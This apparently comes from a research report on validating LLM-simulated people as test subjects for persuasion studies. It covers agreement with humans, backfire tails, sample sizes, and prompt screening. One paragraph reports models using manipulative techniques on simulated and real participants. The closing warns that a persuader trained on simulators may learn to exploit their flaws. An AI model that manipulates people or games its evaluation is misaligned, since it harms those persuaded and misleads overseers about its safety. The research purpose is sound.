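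In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), Chen, Chen and Li showed eight models replies from Reddit's r/changemyview and asked whether each one would change the original poster's mind. Half of the replies had done so. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted too many arguments, while GLM-4.7 rejected too many. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so a tester can't validate one simulator by showing that others give the same answer.

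*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. The same persuader debated real participants and simulated versions of them based on their self-descriptions, and a judge model gave it similar average scores with both. But the scores measure the persuader's performance, and similar averages don't show whether each simulation resisted when the real person did.

Simulated people also change what the persuader says. In DeepMind's simulated policy conversations, 64.5% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when its instructions called for one, compared with 30.3% in conversations with real participants. Without such instructions, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this is because simulated participants interact differently from real ones. The researchers had told some simulated participants to challenge the model's advice, which may have provoked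 more pressure. A backfire in such a conversation could therefore be a reaction to messages that real people would seldom receive.

Rewriting the simulator's instructions may not fix this. *AutoSim* (2026) found that simulated users of a search system wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Better prompts changed such statistics, but a classifier could still easily distinguish simulated users from real ones. Someone who is tired of a persuader may type "ok" or leave, and a simulator that always writes a polite paragraph will not reproduce that.

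### Validating a simulator

Before using a simulator to study backfire, a tester should compare its results with those of a human experiment that had a neutral control group. The simulated people should go through both the persuasion and control conditions, with the same questions and the same mix of starting opinions as the human participants.

| What should match | What to compare | How a simulator might fail |
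|---|---|---|
| Average | The persuasive effect, with arguments on both sides | It agrees with whoever spoke last |
| Spread | Variation in rating changes in each group | Everyone moves by about the same amount |
| Negative tail | Large moves away from the position, in both groups | Nobody hardens, or only personas told to do so |
| Subgroup order | Which groups move most and least | It exaggerates stereotypes about a party or age group |
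| Quitting | When people leave, and from which group | It always finishes the conversation |
| Change over time | Opinion after a week and a month | It still has the whole conversation in front of it |

Matching the average human response isn't enough to show that a simulator can reveal backfire, because a simulator that moves everyone by +6 points could match a human average of +6 and still miss every person who moved the other way.

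Measuring the negative tail takes the most human data. If 5% of people move sharply away, estimating that share to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 people in each group. Moore and colleagues' basic text condition had 32 people, and a sample of that size would include none of these people about one time in five.

Change over time is probably the hardest to simulate. Telling a model that a month has passed doesn't make it forget an argument or discuss it with friends. A tester could delete the conversation, but would then have to decide what the simulated person remembers, which is what the follow-up was supposed to measure.

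The human studies used for checking must be separate from those used to build or adjust the simulator. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) recommends using separate sets of human conversations for the two purposes. Holding back whole studies, with different topics and persuaders, is better still, because a simulator could learn the quirks of one experiment.

Famous experiments make poor tests because their results may be in the model's training data. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that models reproduced some classic psychological effects only when the prompt named the experiment. Unpublished results, or studies run after the training data ends, are better tests. The tester should set the acceptable error for each row of the table before seeing the results.

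Running more simulations doesn't replace any of this. With 100,000 simulated conversations, a tester could estimate the simulator's backfire rate as 2.0%, give or take 0.1 points, while the human rate was 10%. That 0.1-point margin covers only the randomness in the simulator.

### What simulations are good for now

Simulated persuadees are already useful for screening prompts. Before anyone pays a participant, they can reveal that a persuader refuses the task, argues for the wrong side or invents facts. Suppose a developer has 40 prompts, and testing each on people takes 1,000 participants. Simulation could narrow the 40 to 5, and the developer could then test those 5 along with 3 picked at random from the rejected 35. This takes 8,000 participants instead of 40,000. If the rejected prompts do as well with people as the selected ones, the screening isn't working.

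Simulations are also a reasonable way to check the scoring code, suggest hypotheses and look for extreme manipulation that would be unethical to try on people. When the real target of persuasion is an AI, testing that AI directly is the right way to measure its susceptibility. For example, a company whose AI purchasing agent negotiates with other companies' AI sales agents needs to know how easily they can sway it.

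None of the simulators described here has passed the checks needed to estimate how often persuasion backfires on people, which subgroups it harms or how long its effects last. A lack of bad reactions from simulated people also doesn't show that a persuader is safe to release. A persuader trained against these simulators may also learn to exploit their weaknesses, and with the ordinary persuadee in Moore and colleagues' study, it could learn to repeat itself.
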